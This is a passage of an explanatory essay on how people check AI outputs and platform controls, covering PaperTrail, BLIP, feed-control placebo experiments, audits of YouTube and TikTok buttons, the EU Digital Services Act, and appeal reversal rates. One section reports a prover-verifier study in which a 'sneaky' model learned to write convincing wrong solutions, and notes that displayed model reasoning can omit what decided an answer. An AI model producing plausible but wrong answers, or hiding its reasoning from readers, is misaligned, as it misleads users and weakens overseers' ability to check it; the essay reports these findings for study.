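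Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested PaperTrail on 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each was asked to correct and improve two drafts of about 300 words that a language model had written about four papers on Mars exploration. One draft compared the papers, and the other defended one of them against likely criticism. The participants could question the model about the papers. They used PaperTrail for one draft and an interface with ordinary citations for the other, where clicking on a highlighted passage opened the matching source text. The ordinary interface was already a fairly good design, so the experiment tested what finer evidence adds to citations and did not test whether citations are better than none.

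| Average | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Share of the draft left unchanged (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

People who saw the detailed evidence trusted the model less and found it less usable, by more than chance would easily explain. They kept about as much of its text, and the differences in editing and confidence were small enough to be chance.

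The participants' comments suggest why. The researchers had asked them to aim for 20 minutes a task, and more than half mentioned a lack of time. The system was slow, and one participant called it "excruciatingly" so. Others found the screen cluttered, with windows that showed only a line or two of text at once. One said the time limit led them to depend on the AI more and check it less. All these problems made checking harder, but they were partly faults of a prototype, and a faster version with a simpler screen might produce a different result.

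One reason to be careful about the experiment's main finding is that the researchers excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished. Those 12 had barely used the system, typed gibberish or reported that the delays had kept them from engaging with the evidence. The remaining 26 were probably more diligent than typical users, so ordinary users might have changed even less in response to the evidence.

The other is the measure of editing, which counts changed words regardless of their importance. Two of the papers propose settlements, one for 50 people and one for 36. If a draft gave one settlement the other's size, a careful reader would correct a single number. In a draft with 180 scored words, that correction would lower the unchanged share from 1 to about 0.994. Someone who rewrote every sentence in a livelier style but left the mistake would score far lower, and so appear far less reliant on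 the model. People might therefore have found more errors with PaperTrail without changing more words. To find out, the researchers would have had to plant known errors in the drafts and count how many survived.

For the same reason, we can't tell whether the fall in trust was justified. It would be if the drafts were worse than people had assumed, but some of it could also be a response to PaperTrail's mistakes. In tests of how well it picks out claims, PaperTrail recovered 88% of those that human annotators had marked in one collection and 62% of those that another language model had marked in a second. If it missed a claim in a paper, it might wrongly show the matching sentence in the answer as unsupported.

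PaperTrail may have changed behaviour in a way the averages don't show. With ordinary citations, participants who trusted the model more also kept more of its text (a correlation of 0.57). With PaperTrail, the correlation was only 0.06. Perhaps some participants were deciding claim by claim instead of acting on a general impression. With 26 participants and many correlations to choose from, the difference could also be due to chance.

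### The smallest passage that gives the same answer

PaperTrail offers a great deal of evidence, whereas the tool described in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026), called BLIP, is designed to offer as little as possible. The researchers work with journalists who use language models to extract facts from police records, such as the name of an officer who used force. One case file can run to dozens of pages, and there are thousands of files. A journalist who has to read a whole file to check one name saves no time by using the model.

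BLIP looks for a short passage that leads the same model to the same answer. If *T* is the full text, *Q* the question and *L* the model, then a passage *P* taken from *T* counts as *verifiable provenance* when

*L*(*P*, *Q*) means the same as *L*(*T*, *Q*).

The program first discards large blocks of text that seem unnecessary for the answer. It then removes individual sentences, querying the model again as it goes, until removing any remaining sentence would change the answer.

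Simpler methods often fail this test. When asked to point to the sentences behind their own answers, three models chose sentences that reproduced the answer only 53% to 74% of the time on average, depending on the model. Retrieving the most relevant tenth of the text reproduced the answer 49% to 78% of the time across five document collections. BLIP's passages always reproduce the answer, because the program rejects any that do not, and they average between 3% and 11% of the text. Finding a passage takes roughly 4 to 10 seconds and costs slightly more than asking the original question.

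But reproducing an answer does not make it correct. If the model misreads a sentence, BLIP will find that sentence, which can be helpful because the reader sees the source of the mistake. In one passage, the words "Involved officer: reporting officer" came before a name, and it was unclear whether the man had used force or only written the report. A journalist who sees that line knows to check which he did.

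Errors of omission are more worrying. Suppose page 3 of a file names Officer Anderson, but page 30 corrects the name. If the model overlooks the correction and answers "Anderson", deleting page 30 will not change its answer, so BLIP will cut that page. The journalist will see a short, clear passage that supports the wrong name. Precise evidence could then make the error harder to find than no evidence would, because a journalist with no passage might have searched the file and found page 30. PaperTrail's list of omitted claims is designed to catch such errors, but it adds to the clutter that users complained about.

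Lin and colleagues asked eight people to judge answers to questions about four documents. Some answers came with BLIP's passage, some with passages from a standard search, and some with no evidence. The participants rated BLIP's passages 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness and the search passages 3.1. They thought BLIP's passages contained the right amount of information 82% of the time, compared with about 21% for the search passages. When evidence was missing or poor, they often went back to keyword searches and skimmed 18 matches on average.

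These scores are first impressions from only eight people, and people can find a passage useful even if it doesn't help them catch a mistake. BLIP scored lowest on the police records (4.1), the kind of document it was built for. As with PaperTrail, a better test would include answers the researchers knew were wrong.

Finer evidence made PaperTrail harder to use but made BLIP more useful than retrieved passages. The tasks were very different, since BLIP's users compared one short passage with one answer, whereas PaperTrail's had to work through many claims from four papers while rewriting a text under time pressure. Both results fit the idea that people value evidence when it makes checking easy, which we would also expect from Fok and Weld's theory of verifiable explanations once we count the reader's effort.

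### Training for solutions that people can check

All these tools add evidence after a model has written its answer. Another approach is to train the model to write answers that are easier to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), using school mathematics problems.

Researchers trained a large model, the *prover*, to write solutions, and a much smaller one, the *verifier*, to judge whether they were correct. The prover was rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and with wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers retrained the verifier on the new solutions, so that it learned to reject the kinds of wrong solutions that had fooled it, and then trained the prover again in both roles.

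People with little time also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions. When the researchers trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became harder for people to check. But the model trained for checkable solutions solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness, a loss of accuracy the researchers call a "legibility tax". In the four-function scheme, this loss comes from making solutions more verifiable, since the researchers measured whether people could tell right solutions from wrong ones, not whether people understood them.

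It may be possible to avoid the tax by having one model solve the problem in whatever way works best and another rewrite the solution so that people can check it. The rewritten version would no longer describe how the first model found the answer, but someone checking a sum does not need to know that.

The sneaky prover is a more serious concern, because people became worse at spotting its mistakes as training went on. The same method taught one model to write clear, correct solutions and another to write convincing wrong ones. A chatbot trained to please its users may learn some of the sneaky model's habits if they reward answers that merely look right, even though a company would not release that model on purpose. School mathematics is also an easy case, because the researchers had the correct answers and could tell which prover was which, whereas most questions people ask a chatbot have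 no answer key.

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and some products show users this reasoning or a summary of it. The text can leave out what mattered, though readers may take it for a record of how the model reached its answer. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so the displayed steps are becoming a less complete record. This may do little harm for a mathematics problem, since a reader can test each step on its own. It matters more when someone asks a chatbot which of two loans to take, because the model may never have written down the consideration that decided its answer.

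## Whether controls and appeals work in practice

A follower who is tired of AI images presses "see less" under the lake picture, while the photographer who took it presses "request a review". Neither can tell from the screen whether the button will work. Researchers have tested several feed controls by varying what a button does and comparing the resulting feeds for people or test accounts. In experiments on appeals, researchers have mostly asked people how fair a process seems, so these studies provide much less evidence about whether appeals correct mistakes.

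### A slider that did nothing

In an early test reported in *The illusion of control* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues gave people a Twitter feed with a slider that was supposed to set how popular the posts would be. The slider worked for some people and produced random posts for others. People were more satisfied with the feed when they had a slider, whether or not it worked. When the posts did not match what they had asked for, they often blamed themselves, even if the slider was random.

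If this result generalizes, a company could please its users by adding controls that do nothing. But the fake slider may have been useful by accident. The feed showed only ten posts at a time, so people who moved the slider saw posts they would otherwise have missed.

In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) removed that advantage by letting everyone scroll for as long as they liked within a 60-second session. They analysed answers from 762 American adults, randomly divided into five groups. Two groups had no controls; one saw posts in chronological order and the other in random order. The other three groups had a working popularity slider, a placebo slider that shuffled the posts, or a button that only swapped the first two threads.

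The 2018 slider had raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. In the new experiment, the largest difference between any two groups was about 0.13 points on the same scale. The researchers then repeated the test with 123 Twitter users, copying more of the original method, and again found little effect.

Only about 30% of people given a slider in the main experiment used it. Using the placebo slider raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%, and people who felt in control liked the feed more. Hsu and colleagues attribute this to expectations, since the swap button brought no similar gain. But they could not assign people to use the slider, and those who chose to use it may have differed from those who didn't.

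The working slider did no better than the placebo on these measures. A platform that surveys users about a new control could therefore get the same answers whether or not the control works, so it has to check the feed to find out.

### What YouTube's buttons prevented

In 2022 Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's feedback controls with 22,722 volunteers. Mozilla's browser extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* explains that volunteers were randomly assigned to groups in which pressing the button sent YouTube either one of four kinds of feedback or nothing, with the placebo group serving as the baseline.

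Research assistants compared about 40,000 pairs of videos, each made up of one that a volunteer had rejected and one that YouTube recommended later. If the two were too similar, they counted the second as a bad recommendation. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* gives the share of bad recommendations that each kind of feedback prevented:

| Feedback sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
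|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

With the placebo button, about 23 in every 1,000 later recommendations were bad. If the percentages in the table held for all recommendations, "Not interested" would reduce that number to about 20, and "Don't recommend channel" to about 13. These figures are rough because the assistants mostly judged pairs that a computer model had picked as likely to be similar.

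YouTube objected that the study did not account for how the platform's systems work. In a statement quoted by 9to5Google, it said that its controls do not filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. On this account, someone who rejects one horror video and is then offered another from a different channel has not been ignored, because the button was never meant to remove all horror videos.

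The results for single channels partly support YouTube. Among people with the placebo button, about 0.4% of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video. "Don't recommend channel" cut this to about 0.1%. The button therefore mostly worked as labelled, although Mozilla reasonably asks why any videos from a rejected channel still appeared. Some volunteers may have searched for the channel and watched it again, but Mozilla doubts that this explains every case.

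The "Not interested" button is harder to judge because its name doesn't specify whether the user is rejecting the video, its maker or its subject. Mozilla measured it against the broad meaning and YouTube defended it using a narrow one, so both could be right about the same data.

The experiment also tested whether people give more feedback when it takes less effort. Giving feedback on a recommendation took at least two clicks with YouTube's own buttons and one with Mozilla's. Volunteers who saw Mozilla's button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for those who did not. People varied so much that this difference could have been due to chance. When Mozilla left out anyone who had given feedback more than 50 times, the figures were 50 and 23, and the difference was statistically significant. This supports Guo and Wei's prediction that a control beside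 the content gives users more control. The benefit still depends on how well the control works, so doubling the use of a button that prevents 11% of bad recommendations would achieve little.

### Ten presses on TikTok

TikTok's "Not Interested" button did much better in a recent audit. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran the phone app on simulated devices and trained accounts to show an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. They then copied a trained account's viewing history to several new accounts. Because the copies started out alike, any later difference between their feeds was probably due to what each account did next.

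In one test with cooking videos, two copies kept watching them, two skipped them, and two watched them and then pressed "Not Interested". Each account went through 200 videos:

| What the account did with cooking videos | Share of its feed about cooking | Cooking videos per account |
|---|---|---|
| Watched them | 30.5% | 61 |
| Skipped them | 16% | 32 |
| Pressed "Not Interested" | 4.75% | about 10 |

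After roughly ten presses each, the accounts that used the button ended up with about as many cooking videos as accounts that had never shown any interest in cooking. They saw about 50 fewer cooking videos than the accounts that kept watching. The button gives users real control, but they have to know where to find it. TikTok puts it in the share menu, or behind a long press on the video.

Kaplan and colleagues then compared skipping with pressing the button in 15 further runs, five for each topic. The button reduced the topic significantly more in ten of them. Their statistical test treats each video as a separate observation, although what an account sees depends on what it did before, so the differences are somewhat less certain than they look. Participants in *The illusion of control* said that they often scrolled quickly past unwanted posts instead of using the official settings, and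 this kind of skipping evidently has some effect on TikTok.

In the last stage, some accounts went back to watching videos on the topic they had rejected. The researchers counted a relapse if such an account then got significantly more of these videos than one that kept rejecting them. Relapses occurred in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and in 5 of 15 after using the button.

In the TikTok experiment, the accounts that stopped pressing the button to reject a topic also started watching it again. None stopped pressing the button while still skipping the videos, so the experiment does not quite show that unwanted topics may return within minutes once a user stops clicking, as reported by Northeastern University (2026), where the researchers work. Bringing a topic back when a user watches it again works well for someone who has changed her mind about cooking. But if someone is trying to stop gambling,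 one evening of watching betting videos could undo the request he made when he was thinking more clearly. TikTok could let him choose whether a rejection lasts until he cancels it or only until he watches the topic again.

The TikTok and YouTube results don't allow a fair comparison of the two companies. The TikTok test accounts rejected every cooking video they recognised, whereas Mozilla's volunteers were real people who gave feedback when they felt like it and might watch similar videos in between. Platforms also change their systems. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits after three years and found that the situation had changed significantly. Small differences in how the test accounts behaved also affected the results. Mozilla's figures are therefore good evidence that a prominent button can have very little effect, but they are not a reliable guide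 to how YouTube's buttons work now.

### Controls that take requests

Since those experiments, platforms have begun to let people say what they want in more detail. Instagram introduced "Your Algorithm" for its short videos in December 2025. It shows people the topics Instagram has inferred they care about and lets them ask for more or less of each. The tool now also covers the main feed and the Explore page, according to Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution*, a reprint of a TechCrunch article from June 2026. TikTok has offered a "Manage Topics" page since 2024. Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* describes TikTok's sliders for different kinds of content, a way to reset the feed, and a YouTube experiment in which people type what they want to see.

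Threads, Meta's text-based app, launched "Your Algo" on 16 June 2026. Users can privately ask for more or less of a topic, and NDTV reports that they can make the request last for one, three or seven days. This is a partial statement of the consequences, because users learn how long the change will last but not how much less of the topic they will see.

How much a request changes depends on a decision that the user never sees. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Shape Your Feed*, describe a system at Meta that turns requests made by text, voice or button into a written profile of what a person wants. A language model then scores each post for how well it fits the profile. Posts that score below a threshold, such as those on a topic the person has rejected, are removed. The system ranks the rest by

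*s* = *α* × *m* + (1 − *α*) × *e*,

where *m* is how well the post matches the person's stated wishes, *e* is how likely the person is to engage with it according to the ordinary ranking system, and *α* is the weight that Meta gives to the stated wishes.

Suppose a woman asks for more posts from close friends, and the system ranks posts by a weighted average of two scores, with weight *α* on matching her request and the rest on engagement. In this invented example, a friend's holiday photo scores 0.9 for matching her request and 0.3 for engagement, while a celebrity video scores 0.1 and 0.8. The photo ranks above the video by 0.60 to 0.45 if *α* is 0.5, but below it by 0.42 to 0.66 if *α* is 0.2. She would see the same button and confirmation in both cases, because the system confirms that it has processed a request before it rearranges the feed.

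Xu and colleagues report that the whole system made feeds more relevant and improved users' sentiment in tests on real traffic. One part of the system uses "feedback pills", which offer specific reasons for disliking a post, such as its topic or style. The pills raised clicks on the control by 3.30% but did not significantly improve the feed on their own, so more clicks on a control are weak evidence that it gives people more control over their feeds.

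Even developers with no reason to mislead users can find it hard to make recommendations reflect users' stated preferences. POPROX, a news recommender built for research, lets readers rate their interest in 14 topics on a five-point scale. In *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025), its team says that making sure these preferences work as expected is still a challenge.

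### Telling a working control from a placebo

The follower who pressed "see less" under the lake picture has no comparison group, so he can't easily tell whether the button works. Suppose 10 in every 100 posts in his feed used to be AI images, and he counts 7 in the next 100 after pressing it. If the button did nothing and his feed varied at random around the old rate, he would still count 7 or fewer about one time in five.

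Waiting longer wouldn't necessarily help users tell whether a control works. Mozilla found that bad recommendations became rarer over time after a user rejected a video, but the effect of the feedback itself did not change significantly. Something other than the feedback evidently caused part of the decline, perhaps changes in which videos were popular or YouTube gradually giving old interests less weight. A volunteer with the placebo button could therefore have seen fewer unwanted videos and concluded that the button worked.

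A "See less" button gives users no prediction that could turn out wrong. Almost any result fits the label, since even three fewer AI images counts as less, and a user who notices no change can suppose that it takes time. If the button said "We will hide every picture labelled as AI-generated for 30 days", one labelled picture on the second day would show that it had failed. In Guo and Wei's audit, 86% of the cues that let users act came with no such statement.

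A consequence statement makes a control easier for users and auditors to test, but it does not make the control work, and a company could write a false one. Mozilla and YouTube would have had less to argue about if YouTube had stated what "Not interested" covered. Some promises would still be hard to check by eye. If a platform promised to halve the number of AI images, the follower would have to count hundreds of posts, so a link to a list of the posts it had held back would help him more.

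Users can also confirm that a platform has recorded a choice without learning how it affected their recommendations. YouTube users can check that a video is gone from their watch history, and Instagram users can check that a topic is gone from their list. Hsu and colleagues say that platforms seldom document exactly what their controls do or give people an easy way to check them.

Weak verifiability makes controls less useful, because users who cannot tell that a button has failed have no reason to try another. If they blame themselves, as people did in the 2018 study, they may not complain either. This is a reason to expect control and verifiability to improve together. Nobody has shown that people with a placebo control end up with less power over their feeds than people with no control, so this is not evidence of a trade-off.

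### What Article 27 requires

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms that use recommender systems to set out the main parameters in their terms and conditions, in plain language, along with any options users have for changing or influencing those parameters. The explanation must cover the most significant criteria behind a recommendation and the reasons for their relative importance. Where a platform offers several ways of ordering content, users must be able to choose between them at any time, through a function that is easy to reach from where the content appears. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one option that is not based on profiling.

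The law therefore requires the choice of feed to be close to the feed itself, but allows the explanation to stay in the terms and conditions, where few people will read it. Graziosi and Passarella, in *Design Transparency Labels*, propose adding a notice to the feed that users could tap to see the main parameters, edit them or turn personalisation off. They want these controls to be reversible and clearly explained, with choices such as "Pause for today" and "Turn off permanently". They present this as a design idea and do not test it on users.

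The proposal resembles what participants asked for in *This is Transparency to Me* (Luria, 2022), a study based on design sessions with 30 casual social media users. They wanted to know whether and how they could change a recommendation algorithm, and disliked vague phrases such as "to improve user experiences". They liked designs that let them play around with parts of the algorithm and see what happened. Such a preview could work as a consequence statement if it showed what the real feed would do.

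Article 27 does not require a platform to state what each "see less" button will change or to publish evidence that it works. A button that did nothing might break a different rule, since the Act also forbids interfaces that deceive users or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions, but one that does very little is harder to challenge, particularly if the company never said how much it would do.

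The option without profiling is easier to verify. If a platform says that a feed shows only posts from followed accounts, in chronological order, any user can check the timestamps and look for posts from accounts she does not follow. She gives up personalisation, which she may value, but platforms can offer both kinds of feed.

### Whether an appeal makes a decision seem fair

To learn what an appeal adds, researchers need to vary it separately from the explanation. In *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Yurrita (2023) criticises most studies for testing explanations in isolation, as ends in themselves. She argues that researchers should judge explanations in relation to people's right to contest a decision. Such explanations would cover why an organisation built and used the system, as well as how the system reached a particular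 result.

In her 2025 thesis, Yurrita Semperena reports an online experiment about a loan application. She varied whether people got an explanation, whether they could appeal and whether a human oversaw the decision. She measured perceptions of *informational* fairness, which concerns how well the decision-maker informs people, and *procedural* fairness, which concerns how it reaches the decision.

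Explanations and appeals improved perceptions of fairness. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) summarizes research in which being able to contest a decision contributed to procedural fairness, with no evidence of an effect from human oversight. People therefore seem to care about being able to appeal as well as being informed, so a lender that offered only a better explanation might still leave its customers feeling that the procedure was unfair.

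It is surprising that oversight had no effect, because many laws and guidelines rely on it. Yurrita Semperena found in later studies that human involvement did make decisions seem fairer. People's views depended on who the decision-maker was, what type of model was used and where the data came from. The statement "a human reviewed this decision" may be too vague to reassure people who don't know what the human could see or change.

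These results measure how fair a decision seems. Nobody in the loan scenario had actually lost a loan, so the experiment cannot show how many refused applicants would have appealed or how many would have won. An appeal button could also work as a placebo, because people who think a process is fair because it includes one may think so even when a program rejects every appeal unread. People who never appeal would be the easiest to mislead, since they would never find out. A study could test this by giving everyone the same button, varying whether a reviewer ever changed a decision, and asking people about fairness before and after they got answers to their appeals.

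### The right to complain to a platform

When a platform restricts a post because it considers the post illegal or against its rules, the Digital Services Act requires it to send the person who posted it a *statement of reasons*. The statement must include the facts the platform relied on, the rule it applied, whether it used automated means and how the person can object. Platforms also send these statements, without personal data, to a public database.

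She then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform must reverse its decision if her complaint gives sufficient grounds, and it may not decide complaints by automated means alone. If she is still dissatisfied, she can take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. That body can find that the platform was wrong, but its decision is not binding.

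An "AI-generated" label may not trigger these rights on its own, because they apply to restrictions such as removing a post, limiting its visibility or suspending an account. If Instagram also stopped recommending the lake picture because it thought she had broken its labelling rules, she would have a better case, although her followers would see no difference.

The Act also requires complaint systems to make it easy to submit precise and well-supported complaints. On 24 October 2025 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had not met this requirement. Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users explain why they disagreed with a decision or attach supporting evidence. Meta denied breaking the law. The company could examine the Commission's file and reply before any final decision.

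If the Commission is right, the photographer could ask Instagram to look again but could not send the original file from her camera. Such an appeal can still succeed, since a person may notice what a program missed. It is most likely to fail when the evidence is outside the platform, such as an original file, a licence to use a song or the context of a joke.

### What a reversal rate leaves out

Platforms must publish how many complaints they receive, how long they take to decide them and how often they reverse a decision. The reversal rate depends on how many mistakes the platform made, who chose to appeal and how strict the reviewers were, and an explanation can affect more than one of these at once. Reversal rates alone therefore can't reliably rank platforms or show that a new explanation helped.

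Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them by mistake, and that its reviewers always get appeals right. The table compares three notices it could send, using invented numbers:

| Notice | Appeals against mistakes | Appeals against correct removals | Reversal rate | Mistakes put right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Your post broke our rules" | 100 | 100 | 50% | 10% |
| Names the rule and quotes the offending words | 100 | 25 | 80% | 10% |
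| Does the same and invites evidence | 400 | 600 | 40% | 40% |

The second notice leads most people who did break the rules not to appeal. The reversal rate rises from 50% to 80%, although the platform corrects no more mistakes. The third notice leads more people to appeal, including many with weak cases. The reversal rate falls to 40%, yet the platform corrects four times as many mistakes. Anyone who judged the notices by their reversal rates would choose the second over the third.

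Reviewers' decisions can also make the success rate of appeals misleadingly high or low. If reviewers approve every appeal to save time, the rate is 100%, but rule-breakers get their posts back too. Success rates from independent bodies may not apply to users in general, because people who pursue a dispute that far are probably more determined, and may have stronger cases, than those who gave up after the platform's first refusal.

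A better comparison would start before anyone appeals. When a platform restricts a post, it could randomly send the user either its usual statement of reasons or a fuller one that shows the evidence. It could then randomly give half of each group an appeal form with space for an argument and attachments, and the other half a plain "request review" button. This would show the separate effects of the explanation and the appeal form, and whether each works better with the other. In the EU, the platform would have to accept evidence from everyone, so it could vary only how prominently it invited them to send it.

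Independent experts would also have to judge a random sample of the original decisions, without knowing which notice each person had received. The sample would have to include decisions that nobody appealed, so that the researchers could count the mistakes that people never challenged. The main result would be the share of wrong decisions that each group got corrected. The researchers would also need to count correct decisions that reviewers wrongly reversed, since a platform could correct every appealed mistake by granting every appeal.

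The experiment would be large but feasible for a big platform. Each of the two groups would need about 680 wrong decisions for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15% in the share corrected. If one decision in ten is wrong, that means checking about 6,800 decisions per group.

The same design could test the concern that a readable reason discourages people from appealing. If wrongly restricted users appealed less often after reading the fuller explanation, and fewer of them got their posts back, the platform would have traded contestability for legibility. If only users who had broken the rules appealed less often, the explanation would have saved them and the reviewers some time.
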